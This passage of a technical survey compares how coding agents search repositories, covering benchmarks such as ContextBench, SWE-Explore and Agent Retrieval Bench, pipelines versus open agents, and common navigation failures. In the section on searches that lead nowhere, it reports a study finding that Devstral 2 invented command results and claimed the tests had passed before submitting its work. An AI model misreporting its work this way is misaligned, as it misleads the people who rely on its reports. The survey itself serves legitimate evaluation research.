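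|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 36.4% |

The F1 scores are lower than the precision and recall in the same row would suggest because each one is an average of the F1 scores for individual issues. An issue with high precision and almost no recall has a low F1, which pulls the average down.

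All four models named most of the right files, but none had a line F1 above 0.35. They reached similar F1 scores in different ways. GPT-5 read code in about six steps of 119 lines each, while Devstral 2 took 22 steps of about 12 lines. GPT-5 therefore read more of the code it needed, but also more code it didn't need.

*CONTEXTBENCH* concludes that models consistently favour recall over precision. At the line level, its figures show this only for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher precision than recall.

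The paper also reports that models with higher recall resolve more issues. The four models rank in the same order by file recall as by resolve rate, while their line F1 scores are close together. But four models are too few to establish a relationship, and a stronger model may be better at both searching and fixing without one causing the other.

### Lines that successful agents read

For SWE-Explore, Zhang and colleagues compared successful runs to mark the code that serves as the reference (see the first section). The 848 issues come from 203 repositories in ten languages and average 2.9 successful runs each.

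A program recorded every read it could match to a file and line range, including editor views, commands such as `sed`, and numbered lines from `grep`. It kept only the lines that the runs had in common. If one run read lines 40–80 of a file and another read lines 60–100, the program kept lines 60–80.

This rule can drop useful code. One agent might learn how a function should behave from its documentation and another from a test, so neither passage would appear in both runs. The passages that a language model added afterwards are meant to fill such gaps.

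SWE-Explore's method needs much less manual work than expert annotation, but it excludes every issue that agents could not solve. It therefore can't measure how well agents search on those issues, which may be the ones where search matters most. CORE-Bench also collected code from agent runs, but it kept useful passages from failed runs because solved runs tend to involve easier tasks and smaller edits.

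Testing agents against what similar agents read is also somewhat circular. GPT-5.4 supplied some of the successful runs and was among the best models at finding the lines taken from those runs. But Gemini 3 Pro also supplied runs and had the lowest line recall of the six models tested, so contributing to the reference doesn't guarantee a good score.

### The right file but not all the lines

SWE-Explore asks each system for a ranked list of up to five regions of code. These are some of the results, with GPT-5.4 as the model for every system except BM25:

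| System | File recall | Line precision | Line recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Codex | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OpenHands | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| mini-swe-agent | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| CoSIL | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| LocAgent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| BM25 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The general agents named about two thirds of the relevant files but less than a fifth of the relevant lines. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents don't explore broadly enough. They also found that their scores tend to rise and fall with repair success.

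Part of the gap comes from the benchmark's answer format. The reference averages 1,578 lines per issue, while the agents' lists were rarely longer than 500. Even the reference covered only 58% of the relevant lines when cut off at 500. The agents' lists were also mostly useful: of the lines the general agents named, 74% to 83% had been read in at least one successful run. An agent may have read much more than it listed, so although the scores show that agents give short answers, they are weaker evidence that agents explore too little.

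CoSIL's high recall may also come from returning whole files, which cover many relevant lines at once. It did so in the one case that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail. They suggest that its graph search contributes too, but the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects.

That case is a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The function `fowlkes_mallows_score` multiplied two 32-bit integers, and the result was too large to store. The reference consists of lines 850–870 of `supervised.py` and lines 245–249 of its test file, 26 lines in total. Codex listed lines 852–859, which include the faulty multiplication, and four other regions in the same two files. Its file recall was 1, but it listed only 13 of the 26 reference lines, for a line recall of 0.50. Its five regions totaled 143 lines, for a precision of 0.09.

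AutoCodeRover listed only lines 787–859 of `supervised.py`, which also include the fault. Its file recall was 0.5 because it left out the test file, although an agent could probably fix this bug without reading the test. Whether tests count as relevant changes the scores a great deal, as in Xue and colleagues' study of embeddings.

BM25 ranked four templates and contribution guides above `supervised.py`. Zhang and colleagues ran BM25 on chunks that included such files, and Xue and colleagues had found that chunking and standard text put it at a disadvantage. Its very low scores here probably understate how well keyword ranking can work.

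Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in mini-swe-agent on both SWE-Explore and ContextBench, so its results give an idea of how much the reference matters:

| | ContextBench | SWE-Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the reference | 460 lines in 4.0 files | 1,578 lines in 4.3 files |
| File recall | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Line precision | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Line recall | 0.59 | 0.12 |

Line scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable. The same model appears to read too much on one and too little on the other. The benchmarks use different issues, and ContextBench's scores come from its harder subset. ContextBench also does not limit the list to five regions, and it instructs agents to leave out test code. But even without these differences, a reference more than three times as long, with almost the same number of files, would raise precision and lower line recall.

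### What the agent needs next

All three references treat search as one task that starts with an issue. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, instead count a file as relevant if reading it would help the agent take its next correct step. Their benchmark has 345 requests with an answer, in four groups:

- 106 describe a change to the code and ask for the related tests.
- 80 give a reviewer's comment and the file it refers to, and ask which other files the agent needs.
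- 101 give the output of a failing test and ask for the source file that caused the failure.
- 58 give one edit and ask which other files it affects.

In one example from Tokio, a Rust library, a reviewer commented on a test file: "Please also test the `drop(tx)` case." The agent already has the test file, so returning it earns no credit. The correct answer is `chan.rs`, which implements the behaviour under test. A similarity-based search would tend to favour the test file.

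No retrieval method was best at all four tasks. A repository map modelled on Aider's did best at tracing failures to their source, where it put 84% of the correct files in its first 20 results. An embedding model did best at finding related tests. These results suggest that a method's ranking depends on what the agent already has and what it needs.

The benchmark mostly scores whole files, which hides some of the difficulty of finding the relevant code within them. Where Qin and Xie also marked the relevant lines, those lines typically made up only 4.7% of the file. Qwen3-Embedding-8B found more of the right files than its smaller 4B version, but the smaller model had a higher line F1. Both models' line F1 scores were below 0.03, so neither came close to isolating the relevant code.

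In practice, the reference is closer to a gold patch than its definition suggests. Qin and Xie identified the correct files mainly from the files developers changed next, such as those in the first commit responding to a review comment. They acknowledge that other useful files may have no label. Codex never opened a labelled file for 27% to 29% of the requests in the first three groups, but it may have found useful code elsewhere in some of those cases.

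Agent Retrieval Bench also includes 82 requests for which the correct answer is to return nothing. For 32 of them, Qin and Xie paired an issue with the wrong repository. The other 50 are real issues whose cause lay outside the project. In one, a user of the Python testing tool pytest reported a `SystemError` on Windows, but the fault was in Python itself.

Precision and recall don't work well for requests that need no code. Recall would require dividing by zero, and precision is zero if the agent returns any file. Qin and Xie instead counted a request as a success if the search tool correctly returned nothing or, when there was an answer, put at least one correct file in its first 20 results. The tool returned nothing whenever its best result scored below a threshold.

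A keyword-based tool rejected all 32 requests paired with the wrong repository but only 34% of the real issues with an outside cause. The pytest report mentions pytest throughout, so it looks like any other pytest issue. When Qin and Xie then set the thresholds using only the real issues, all three search tools did worse than they would have by always returning something. The keyword tool's success rate fell from 50% to 29%. An embedding tool correctly rejected 94% of the issues with an outside cause but also rejected 62% of the requests that had an answer.

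Unlike these tools, an agent can read the code before deciding that the fault lies elsewhere. It may need to open several pytest files to rule pytest out, and a benchmark whose correct answer is "nothing" would count all that reading as a mistake.

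## Fixed pipeline or open exploration

Agentless follows steps that its developers fixed in advance, while SWE-agent and its successors let the model choose what to do next. A fair comparison of the two designs has to use the same model for both. *CONTEXTBENCH* does this by running five scaffolds with GPT-5 on the 500 issues of its Lite subset. Only Agentless is a fixed pipeline. The others are mini-swe-agent, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository.

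| Scaffold | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.403 | 51.2% |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.390 | 45.2% |

Agentless had the lowest file F1 and resolved the fewest issues, though only ten fewer than mini-swe-agent. Among the four agents, those with higher file F1 resolved fewer issues, apart from one tie.

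A plain shell got better retrieval scores than more elaborate tools, so the paper concludes that current agents may be over-engineered. That conclusion fits how precisely the agents selected files. But the three elaborate agents resolved 9 to 20 more issues than mini-swe-agent, so the results don't show that their extra structure was wasted. The nine-issue gaps could be chance, and better search may not explain the larger gap, because a scaffold also affects how the model edits and tests.

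File recall fits the repair results better than F1 does. The three agents with the highest recall resolved the most issues, and Agentless had the lowest recall and resolved the fewest. Irrelevant files may harm GPT-5's repairs less than missing relevant files do, which would count against Cognition's preference for precision. Five systems are too few to confirm this.

The paper reports the best line-level F1 for Agentless, 0.376 compared with 0.312 for mini-swe-agent, but the two figures are probably not comparable. Agentless's F1 is exactly the value obtained from its average precision and recall. The other scaffolds' scores are lower than that calculation would give, as expected if F1 was computed for each issue and then averaged. Mini-swe-agent's F1 would be 0.40 if it were calculated from its average precision and recall.

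### From pipelines to agents

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks with Agentless, the best of several open-source scaffolds tested. The choice of scaffold made a large difference at the time. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% in an early retrieval system to 28.3% in CodeR, which divides the work among several agents.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fixed pipeline and an open-ended agent performed about equally well. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the model as resolving 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, the fixed pipeline, and 49.0% with Anthropic's agent. Agentless generated 40 patches and 40 tests per issue, while the agent made a single attempt.

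In early 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reported that o3-mini resolved 39% of 477 Verified tasks with Agentless and 61% with an internal scaffold for repeated editing and debugging. The 22-point difference isn't purely an effect of the scaffold, because the agent runs used a slightly different version of the model and OpenAI averaged the results of up to five Agentless patches instead of using tests to select one.

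Selecting among candidate patches can raise a pipeline's score a lot. The pipeline in *Kimi-Dev* scored 48.0% with one patch and one test, and 60.4% with 40 of each. If selection had helped o3-mini by the same amount, the agent would still have led by about 10 points.

Several laboratories changed design around this time. These are scores on Verified, as Yang, Wang and colleagues list them:

| Laboratory | Earlier model | Later model |
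|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, pipeline: 48.9% | o3, internal agent: 69.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1, pipeline: 49.2% | V3.1, internal agent: 66.0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi-Dev, pipeline: 60.4% | Kimi K2 (September 2025), agent: 69.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agent: 49.0% | Claude Sonnet 4, agent: 72.7% |

The model and the scaffold both change in the first three rows, so the table can't show how much the new design contributed. A likely reason for the switch is that laboratories had started training models to use tools over many turns, and a pipeline doesn't use that training.

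In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), Dan, Da and colleagues tested eleven leading models on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. They ran three in Claude Code, three in Codex and five in mini-swe-agent, and included no fixed pipelines. Scores ranged from 87.2% to 99.4%, which leaves a pipeline little room to score higher, though one might score nearly as well for less money.

### How much the agent's scaffold matters

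Agents also differ in how much structure they put around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On SWE-Bench Verified, it cites differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The benefit of a more elaborate scaffold seems to shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects SWE-bench Verified results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.9 points higher in its developer's own scaffold than in mini-swe-agent. The difference was 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The developers reported the higher scores and may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark.

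In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in more controlled tests. They ran ten open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on the same 300 Pro issues, using both mini-swe-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models.

Some newer models score higher with the simple scaffold. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested agents three times on each of 53 engineering tasks in software for running language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both passed 75.5% of the time in mini-swe-agent, compared with 73.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 69.8% for Opus 5 in Claude Code. The Codex gap is only three runs out of 159, so it is safer to conclude that Codex and Claude Code brought no gain than that they did harm.

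### Pipeline training for agents

Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that a pipeline can prepare a model for open exploration, because the pipeline's separate questions are easier to train on. In open exploration, an agent may take dozens of turns before its patch passes or fails the tests, so it is hard to tell which turns led to the result.

Kimi-Dev is a 72-billion-parameter model trained for two roles. As the "BugFixer", it finds the file to change and writes a patch. As the "TestWriter", it finds a suitable test file and writes a test that reproduces the bug. Kimi-Dev could already find files well after the first stages of training, so the researchers used reinforcement learning only for writing code. A patch earned a reward if it passed the real tests. A test earned a reward if it failed on the original code and passed after the developers' fix.

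As a pipeline, Kimi-Dev generates patches and tests much as Agentless does. But it keeps every test file that fails on the original code, and it gives each patch a score instead of taking a vote:

```
score = (failing tests that the patch makes pass)
        / (all tests that failed before the patch)
      + (passing tests that still pass)
        / (all tests that passed before the patch)
```

The first part rewards fixing the reported bug, and the second rewards leaving other behaviour intact. Choosing among only three patches with three tests worked better than a majority vote among 40 patches.

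To turn Kimi-Dev into an agent, the researchers trained it further on 5,016 records of runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then resolved 48.6% of Verified in a single attempt, almost the same as the pipeline with one patch and one test, but much less than the full pipeline's 60.4%. The agent gained more from repeated attempts. At least one of ten agent attempts was correct on 74.0% of the tasks, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. A developer without the real tests would need a way to pick the correct attempt.

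The earlier training also reduced the amount of agent data needed. Kimi-Dev needed about 8 million tokens of agent records to match the best single-attempt score that its base model, without the earlier training, reached with about 400 million.

It is less clear that the pipeline format caused this. Counting repeats, more than half of the 150 billion tokens in the first stage of training came from synthetic examples of reasoning and agent-style interaction. The base model had none of this extra training. A better control would be a model trained on the same issues without the pipeline steps.

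### Splitting exploration by subsystem

Another compromise is to let the model explore freely but divide the repository among specialist agents. Fattha and colleagues tested whether this helps with changes that span several files. Their coordinator agent looks over the repository and divides it into areas, such as `lib/ansible/galaxy/`, the code for one of Ansible's command-line tools. Each area has its own agent, which reads the code and summarizes it. When an issue arrives, the coordinator can search the code itself or ask the agents for the relevant areas.

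The researchers added these parts one at a time, using Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout. The table shows how well each version found the files that needed changing in 105 issues, with two earlier systems for comparison:

| System | File F1 | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, without the repository | 0.199 | 1,000 |
| Agentless, file stage only | 0.395 | 4,000 |
| LocAgent | 0.540 | 1,370,000 |
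| Single agent with a Python session | 0.598 | 320,000 |
| Coordinator with a Python session | 0.677 | 650,000 |
| Coordinator with search and reading tools added | 0.695 | 850,000 |
| Coordinator with a map of the areas added | 0.684 | 850,000 |
| Coordinator that can also consult the area agents | 0.664 | 1,120,000 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model explore over many turns. The search and reading tools added only 0.019 to the score, a gain that could be chance. They helped so little because, without them, Haiku wrote Python code that did the same job. Dividing the repository among specialists slightly lowered the score. The coordinator consulted them on about half of the issues. When instructed to consult them on every issue, it scored 0.676, still below its score when working alone.

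Agentless and LocAgent return ranked lists, and precision can drop when these lists are too long. Fattha and colleagues therefore also scored shortened lists, using other issues to choose the length. This raised Agentless's score to 0.429 and LocAgent's to 0.586, so list length explains only a small part of the gap.

Giving Agentless's suggestions to the full system as a starting point changed its score by just 0.006, so the suggestions neither clearly helped nor misled it. Merging the two systems' answers found more of the needed files but added so many wrong ones that F1 fell to 0.509. Specialists might still be useful in repositories too large for one agent to explore, which this study did not test.

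### Cost, repeatability and recovery

Agentless's file stage used less than a hundredth of the coordinator's tokens. The difference in price is smaller, because most of the coordinator's tokens were earlier conversation that the model provider had already processed and charged less to reuse. Exploration can also use far fewer tokens than the coordinator did. Codex, with the larger model GPT-6.1 Terra, used about 110,000 tokens per issue and had the highest score in the study, 0.751. A full Agentless repair also costs more than its file stage, because most of the money goes to writing patches and tests.

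Agentless's file search is more repeatable than the coordinator's. Its score was the same in all three runs on each group of issues because it always took the model's most likely answer at this stage. The coordinator's scores varied, with a 95% margin of ±0.17 around its average on one group of 19 Ansible issues. Agentless's final repairs are less predictable than its file lists because its later steps use random sampling.

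A pipeline's saved answers usually make it easier to debug. But Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that a pipeline can also hide mistakes, because a reasoning model may work through a whole step in one long text. An agent's record at least includes what each command returned.

The two designs also tend to fail differently. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) analysed 150 failures and found that pipelines typically went wrong in an early diagnosis, while agents got stuck in unproductive loops. A pipeline can't revise that diagnosis even after its patches fail validation, as *PatchPilot* (2025) notes, whereas an agent can.

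Kimi-Dev's runs as an agent give a rough idea of how much revision helps. Over three attempts at each Verified task, the agent had a correct fix 605 times when it first finished editing. After more testing and revision, it had 113 more, about 16% of its final successes. The count doesn't separate runs that moved to a different part of the code from those that only improved the patch.

### Which design suits which task

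Pipelines are still a good choice for large batches of small bugs when the issues indicate where the fault is and the budget is tight. They also suit models with little training as agents, as GPT-4o's results suggest. A model's size or price is a poor guide to whether it needs a pipeline. Haiku 4.5, for example, is a small model, but it was far better at finding files when it explored than when it followed Agentless's steps.

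Open exploration seems better suited to vague issues and to changes that span several files, especially if those files include documentation or configuration. Only open exploration can propose a new file, since Agentless selects from existing files. The fixes in Fattha and colleagues' study created ten new source files, and the best agents predicted the exact path of about three.

A simple scaffold is usually enough for a strong model to repair issues, but more open-ended work may need more structure. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues had models build whole programs, the stronger models benefited most from an elaborate scaffold. Adding five components to mini-swe-agent, including file tools, planning and subagents, raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2. File tools and subagents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's,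 helped most consistently. General-purpose subagents and automatic shortening of the history sometimes lowered the score.

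## How agents go wrong when they navigate a repository

An agent that chooses its own steps can make many kinds of mistakes, such as searching for a function that doesn't exist, reading the same file repeatedly, or fixing only one of several places that share a bug. The record of its run, called a trajectory, shows these mistakes but not whether they caused the agent to fail. An agent stuck on a hard issue tends to search and reread more, and might have failed anyway. The best evidence that a mistake causes failures comes from experiments in which a change to the tools makes the mistake rarer and the agent then resolves more issues.

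### How SWE-agent's failed runs ended

Yang and colleagues analyzed 248 runs in which SWE-agent, using GPT-4 Turbo, failed to resolve a SWE-bench Lite issue. They gave GPT-4o each run with the agent's patch and the gold patch, and had it assign the run to one of nine categories.

| Category | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong fix in a reasonable place, or a fix that was too narrow (two categories) | 52.0% |
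| Repeated failed edits | 23.4% |
| The other six categories combined | 24.6% |

Two of those six categories describe failed localization. In one, the agent never opened or saw the right file. In the other, it opened the right file but didn't find or edit a relevant place. Together, these two made up less than a quarter of the total. The other four cover problems such as giving up early or running out of budget.

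These labels are rough. Yang and colleagues checked 15 runs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 13 of them (87%). Giving each run a single label also hides overlaps. A fix can be too narrow because the agent never read the other code that calls the function it changed, so poor navigation may have contributed to more failures than the labels show.

Repeated failed edits are probably less common with newer editors that don't need line numbers. With SWE-agent's original editor, an attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance if the first try failed. Even so, 113 of the 286 runs that resolved an issue on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit.

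### Searches that lead nowhere

An agent may search for a plausible name that doesn't occur in the code, as did the agent that searched Django for `oauth2`, a name from the user's own example. Neither SWE-agent's categories nor ContextBench's measures count such searches, so it is unclear how common they are.

A single failed search does little harm, but repeating it wastes turns. SWE-agent's prompt warns that a failed command will fail again unless the agent changes it. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent whose file viewer suggests a correction when the model gets a path slightly wrong, but the paper does not test that feature separately.

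An agent can also act as if a search had succeeded. *CONTEXTBENCH* reports that Devstral 2 often wrote out a whole investigation in one reply, including results it had not received. In one Django run, a single reply contained 107 commands, along with claims that the model had found the issue and that the tests passed. Because mini-swe-agent accepts one command at a time, it rejected the reply. The model then submitted its work. The paper suggests, as one explanation, that Devstral 2's training did not match mini-swe-agent's rules.

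The opposite problem occurs when a search returns too many results and the agent inspects every one. This habit seems to cause failures, because SWE-agent resolved more issues when its search listed the results together instead of one by one, with nothing else changed.

Scrolling can become a similar habit. After four `scroll_down` commands in a row, SWE-agent typically scrolled again. Observations like this led to the advice in its prompt to jump to a line with `goto`, and Yang and colleagues found that such tips reduced the mistakes they addressed.

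### Rereading the same code

*CONTEXTBENCH* measures rereading as redundancy, the share of each new read that the agent has already seen. If an agent reads lines 1–100 of a file and then lines 51–150, the second read has a redundancy of 0.5. Redundancy averaged 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67 for Devstral 2 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Rereading doesn't seem to separate good agents from bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reread the most and resolved the most issues. It read in many small steps, which gives more chances for overlap than GPT-5's few large ones. Some rereading is sensible, for example to check a function after editing it or to recover an output that the scaffold has removed from the history.

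*CONTEXTBENCH* also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the needed code earliest. The paper measures this as the share of the gold context the agent has seen so far, averaged over all its reading steps. Rereading can raise this average, because each extra step after a successful search counts at the highest share reached. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents that reread more also find code sooner.

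SHERLOC warns the model when it repeats an unproductive call. When Tamoyan and colleagues removed the warning in a test on 100 issues, the F1 score for finding files fell from 63.2% to 61.8%, a small difference for a test of this size. Loops may do more harm by wasting money than by reducing accuracy.

### Settling on the wrong place

An agent may stop searching because it has found code that looks like the right place. Often that code matches the wording of the issue or is where the error appears, but the cause is elsewhere.

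In one Django issue, a check reported error E028 because two models had the same database table name. Agentless chose ten files, including five from the folder that defines database models, but left out `model_checks.py`, which contains the check. It then changed how Django works out a table's name. The developers' fix made the check give a warning instead of an error when a project uses database routers. Agentless can't run text searches, but a search for `E028` would probably have led to the right file.

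Agents don't always search again when their first approach fails. Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent usually kept editing the same area instead. They suggest that the model had too much text in its context or stuck too closely to its current plan. Failed runs took 21 steps on average, while successful ones took a median of 12, so the extra steps rarely led to success.

An experiment with SHERLOC shows that a bad lead can cause a failure. SHERLOC gives a repair agent a diagnosis, with a location, a suspected cause and a suggested fix. GPT-5.2 graded these diagnoses against the gold patches. This table shows how often OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B resolved the issues with and without them:

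| Quality of the diagnosis | Issues | Resolved without it | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 317 | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| Weaker | 182 | 38.5% | 31.3% |

The agent made about 13 fewer repairs with the weaker diagnoses. Even without any diagnosis, it did much worse on those issues than on others, so the issues that mislead a search agent are often hard anyway. The failures seem to come partly from the weaker diagnoses and partly from the difficulty of the issues.

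An agent can also fail after reaching the right file. SHERLOC identified exactly the right files for 371 issues. Across ten combinations of model and scaffold, repair agents resolved 82.5% of these issues when SHERLOC's line ranges covered every place the developers edited, and 59.9% of the rest. This gap probably overstates the effect of finding the lines, because a fix with one short edit is easier both to locate and to write.

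Showing the agent what is near its first match seems to help. RepoNav's list of neighbouring functions helped the agent choose the right function within a file, and Lin and colleagues' comments about callers made successful searches more consistent.

### Changing only some of the files

An agent can fix a bug in one place and miss it in others. In one Django issue, several database backends ignored a `TIME_ZONE` setting. OpenHands searched for the name of an SQL function that only MySQL uses, then fixed only the MySQL code. The SQLite and Oracle code needed the same fix. The agent had already listed both folders and reproduced the bug in SQLite.

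*Beyond Accuracy* studied this problem using 404 bugs whose fixes had at least two separate blocks of changed lines, called hunks. Most of the bugs came from Java projects, and 32 came from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often each agent changed all the files that the developers had changed, and how often its patch passed the tests.

| Agent | Model | Changed all the developers' files | Passed all tests |
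|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 75.3% | 87.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 40.4% | 27.0% |

Agents missed at least one file that the developers had changed in a quarter to three fifths of cases, but a successful fix didn't always require changing all of those files. Claude Code repaired 375 bugs and changed all the developers' files for only 267, so at least 108 of its successful patches left one or more of those files unchanged. For example, to fix a Java program that could crash on a missing value, the developers changed three files to add a safe way of comparing values, while Claude Code added a check in the file where the crash could occur. Both patches passed the tests.

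Some of those 108 patches may still be incomplete, since tests don't always cover every affected place. The repair rates are also hard to compare with those on SWE-bench, because these agents had scripts that ran the failing tests and printed full error traces, which SWE-bench agents do not get.

The two stronger agents did about as well when a bug's fix was spread over several files, which is surprising. Claude Code repaired 93% of bugs whose fixes were in different functions of one file and 92% of those whose fixes were in distant files or packages. For Codex, the figures were 85% and 92%. Both agents had their worst or nearly worst results on the bugs with the most scattered fixes, but there were only 15 of these.

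*MM-IssueLoc* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents have much more trouble finding all the relevant files when a change spans many of them. The benchmark contains 652 issues that include screenshots or other images, graded from easy to hard by how many files the developers changed. The first ten files listed by OpenHands with GPT-5.2 included every changed file for 83.1% of the easy issues and 2.8% of the hard ones.

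Much of that drop follows from the way the benchmark scores answers. An agent that finds each needed file 80% of the time would find both files for 64% of issues that need two, but all the files for only 17% of issues that need eight. If a fix changed more than ten files, no list of ten could include them all. The score of a search method based on embeddings fell similarly, from 74.2% to 4.0%, so the problem isn't specific to agents.

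*Beyond Accuracy* also tested a possible remedy, a set of nine commands called Maple that look up classes, methods and pieces of code. Out of 82 bugs, Gemini CLI changed all the needed files for 48 with Maple and 42 without it, and repaired 47 with Maple and 39 without it. With Maple, Qwen Code changed all the needed files for only one more bug and repaired only two more. Gemini CLI used Maple to fetch code for 83% of the bugs, compared with 55% for Qwen Code, which sometimes looked only at the folder tree. The gains are promising but small, and Gemini CLI's patches failed to compile more often with Maple.

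### Reading too much or too little

Agents read a lot before they change anything. Tamoyan and colleagues ran five models in two scaffolds and found that the agents spent an average of 18.5 turns, or 48% of the run, looking for the fault before their first patch. The search used more than 320,000 tokens per issue.

*Beyond Accuracy* identifies "over-exploration without action" as one of two main ways agents fail. Its example is Claude Code. In failed runs, 14.6% of its commands were text searches and 17.6% were edits, compared with 8.9% and 22.6% in successful runs. However, Claude Code failed on only 29 bugs, and the edits those bugs needed varied more than the edits for the bugs it fixed. It may have searched more in the failed runs because the bugs were harder.

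Gemini CLI showed the other main failure, editing without checking the result. In failed runs, edits made up 42.9% of its commands, compared with 25.8% in successful ones, and tests made up a smaller share. Qwen Code spent many commands changing folders, but the share was similar in failed runs (17.0%) and successful ones (15.4%), so this habit is unlikely to explain the failures, although it still wastes turns.

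Long runs can also exhaust an agent's budget. SWE-agent reached its $4 limit in 31% of all runs on the full benchmark, but in only 7% of successful ones. Yang and colleagues doubt that a larger budget would have helped much, because the successful runs usually finished early.

Tests that shorten an agent's history give mixed evidence on whether a full context window causes failures. Without its usual shortening of older outputs, SHERLOC's F1 score for files fell from 63.2% to 59.8%, but it named exactly the right set of files more often (39% of issues, up from 37%). When Lindenbauer and colleagues removed old outputs from SWE-agent's history, the main benefit was a lower cost.

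Making the agent stop searching had a larger effect. If SHERLOC uses up its turns, it gets a final prompt to answer from what it has already found. Removing this prompt lowered the F1 score to 58.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem in Sutawika and colleagues' tests when they weren't reminded to answer. In such cases the agent may have searched well but failed to stop and answer.

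Agents can also fail by reading too little code. In an issue from the Python library Requests, the agent Prometheus had to remove headers with no value. It read the methods that get and set items in the `CaseInsensitiveDict` class, but not the constructor. Its patch then created the object with a kind of input that the class couldn't handle, so headers disappeared and 26 tests failed. The developers fixed the issue with a single line that removed the empty headers after the program had combined them.

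### Finding the code but not using it

An agent may read the code it needs and then ignore it. During the `TIME_ZONE` repair, OpenHands opened the class that shows Django's standard way of getting a connection's time zone, but then wrote its own lookup.

*CONTEXTBENCH* tries to measure this with a score called usage drop, which compares the agent's final list of the code it used with everything it read:

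```
drop = 1 − (needed code on the agent's final list)
           / (needed code the agent saw at any point)
```

If an agent reads 40 needed lines and lists 30 of them, the drop is 0.25. These are the averages for the four models in mini-swe-agent, beside their resolve rates:

| Model | Usage drop | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 36.4% |
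| Devstral 2 | 0.44 | 40.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left out the most code and resolved the fewest issues. *CONTEXTBENCH* concludes that losing this code leads to failed repairs, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The score depends on what an agent reports, and an agent can learn from a passage without listing it. The two models may also just be weaker at repair. Comparing successful and failed runs by the same model would be more informative.

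*Beyond Accuracy* gives more direct evidence that locating the files is not enough. All four of its agents failed to repair the same 12 bugs, although at least one agent changed all the right files for seven of them. Three agents changed all the right files for the same bug in Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing data, and still failed to fix it. Qwen Code changed all the right files for 163 bugs but repaired only 109, so it failed to repair at least 54 bugs despite changing the right files. In some of these cases, it may have edited the wrong part of the right file.

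A better search tool is unlikely to solve this problem by itself. Tamoyan and colleagues removed parts of SHERLOC's diagnoses one at a time, and removing the suggested fix reduced the benefit to the repair agent the most. The agent apparently needed help deciding what to change as well as where to change it.

### How far the studies agree

Other trajectory studies sort mistakes differently. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), Islem Bouzenia and Michael Pradel examined 120 runs, totaling 2,822 steps, by three agents, including AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They looked for recurring sequences of actions and judged whether each action fitted the agent's stated reasoning and the result it received. They included about ten successful runs per agent, which allows some comparison with failures but is too few to measure rare mistakes precisely.

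*Beyond Final Code* (2025), by Zhi Chen, Wei Ma and Lingxiao Jiang, focuses on the errors that occur when agents run code during a repair. This helps find errors that agents struggle to fix, but it can miss bad navigation because opening the wrong file usually produces no error message.

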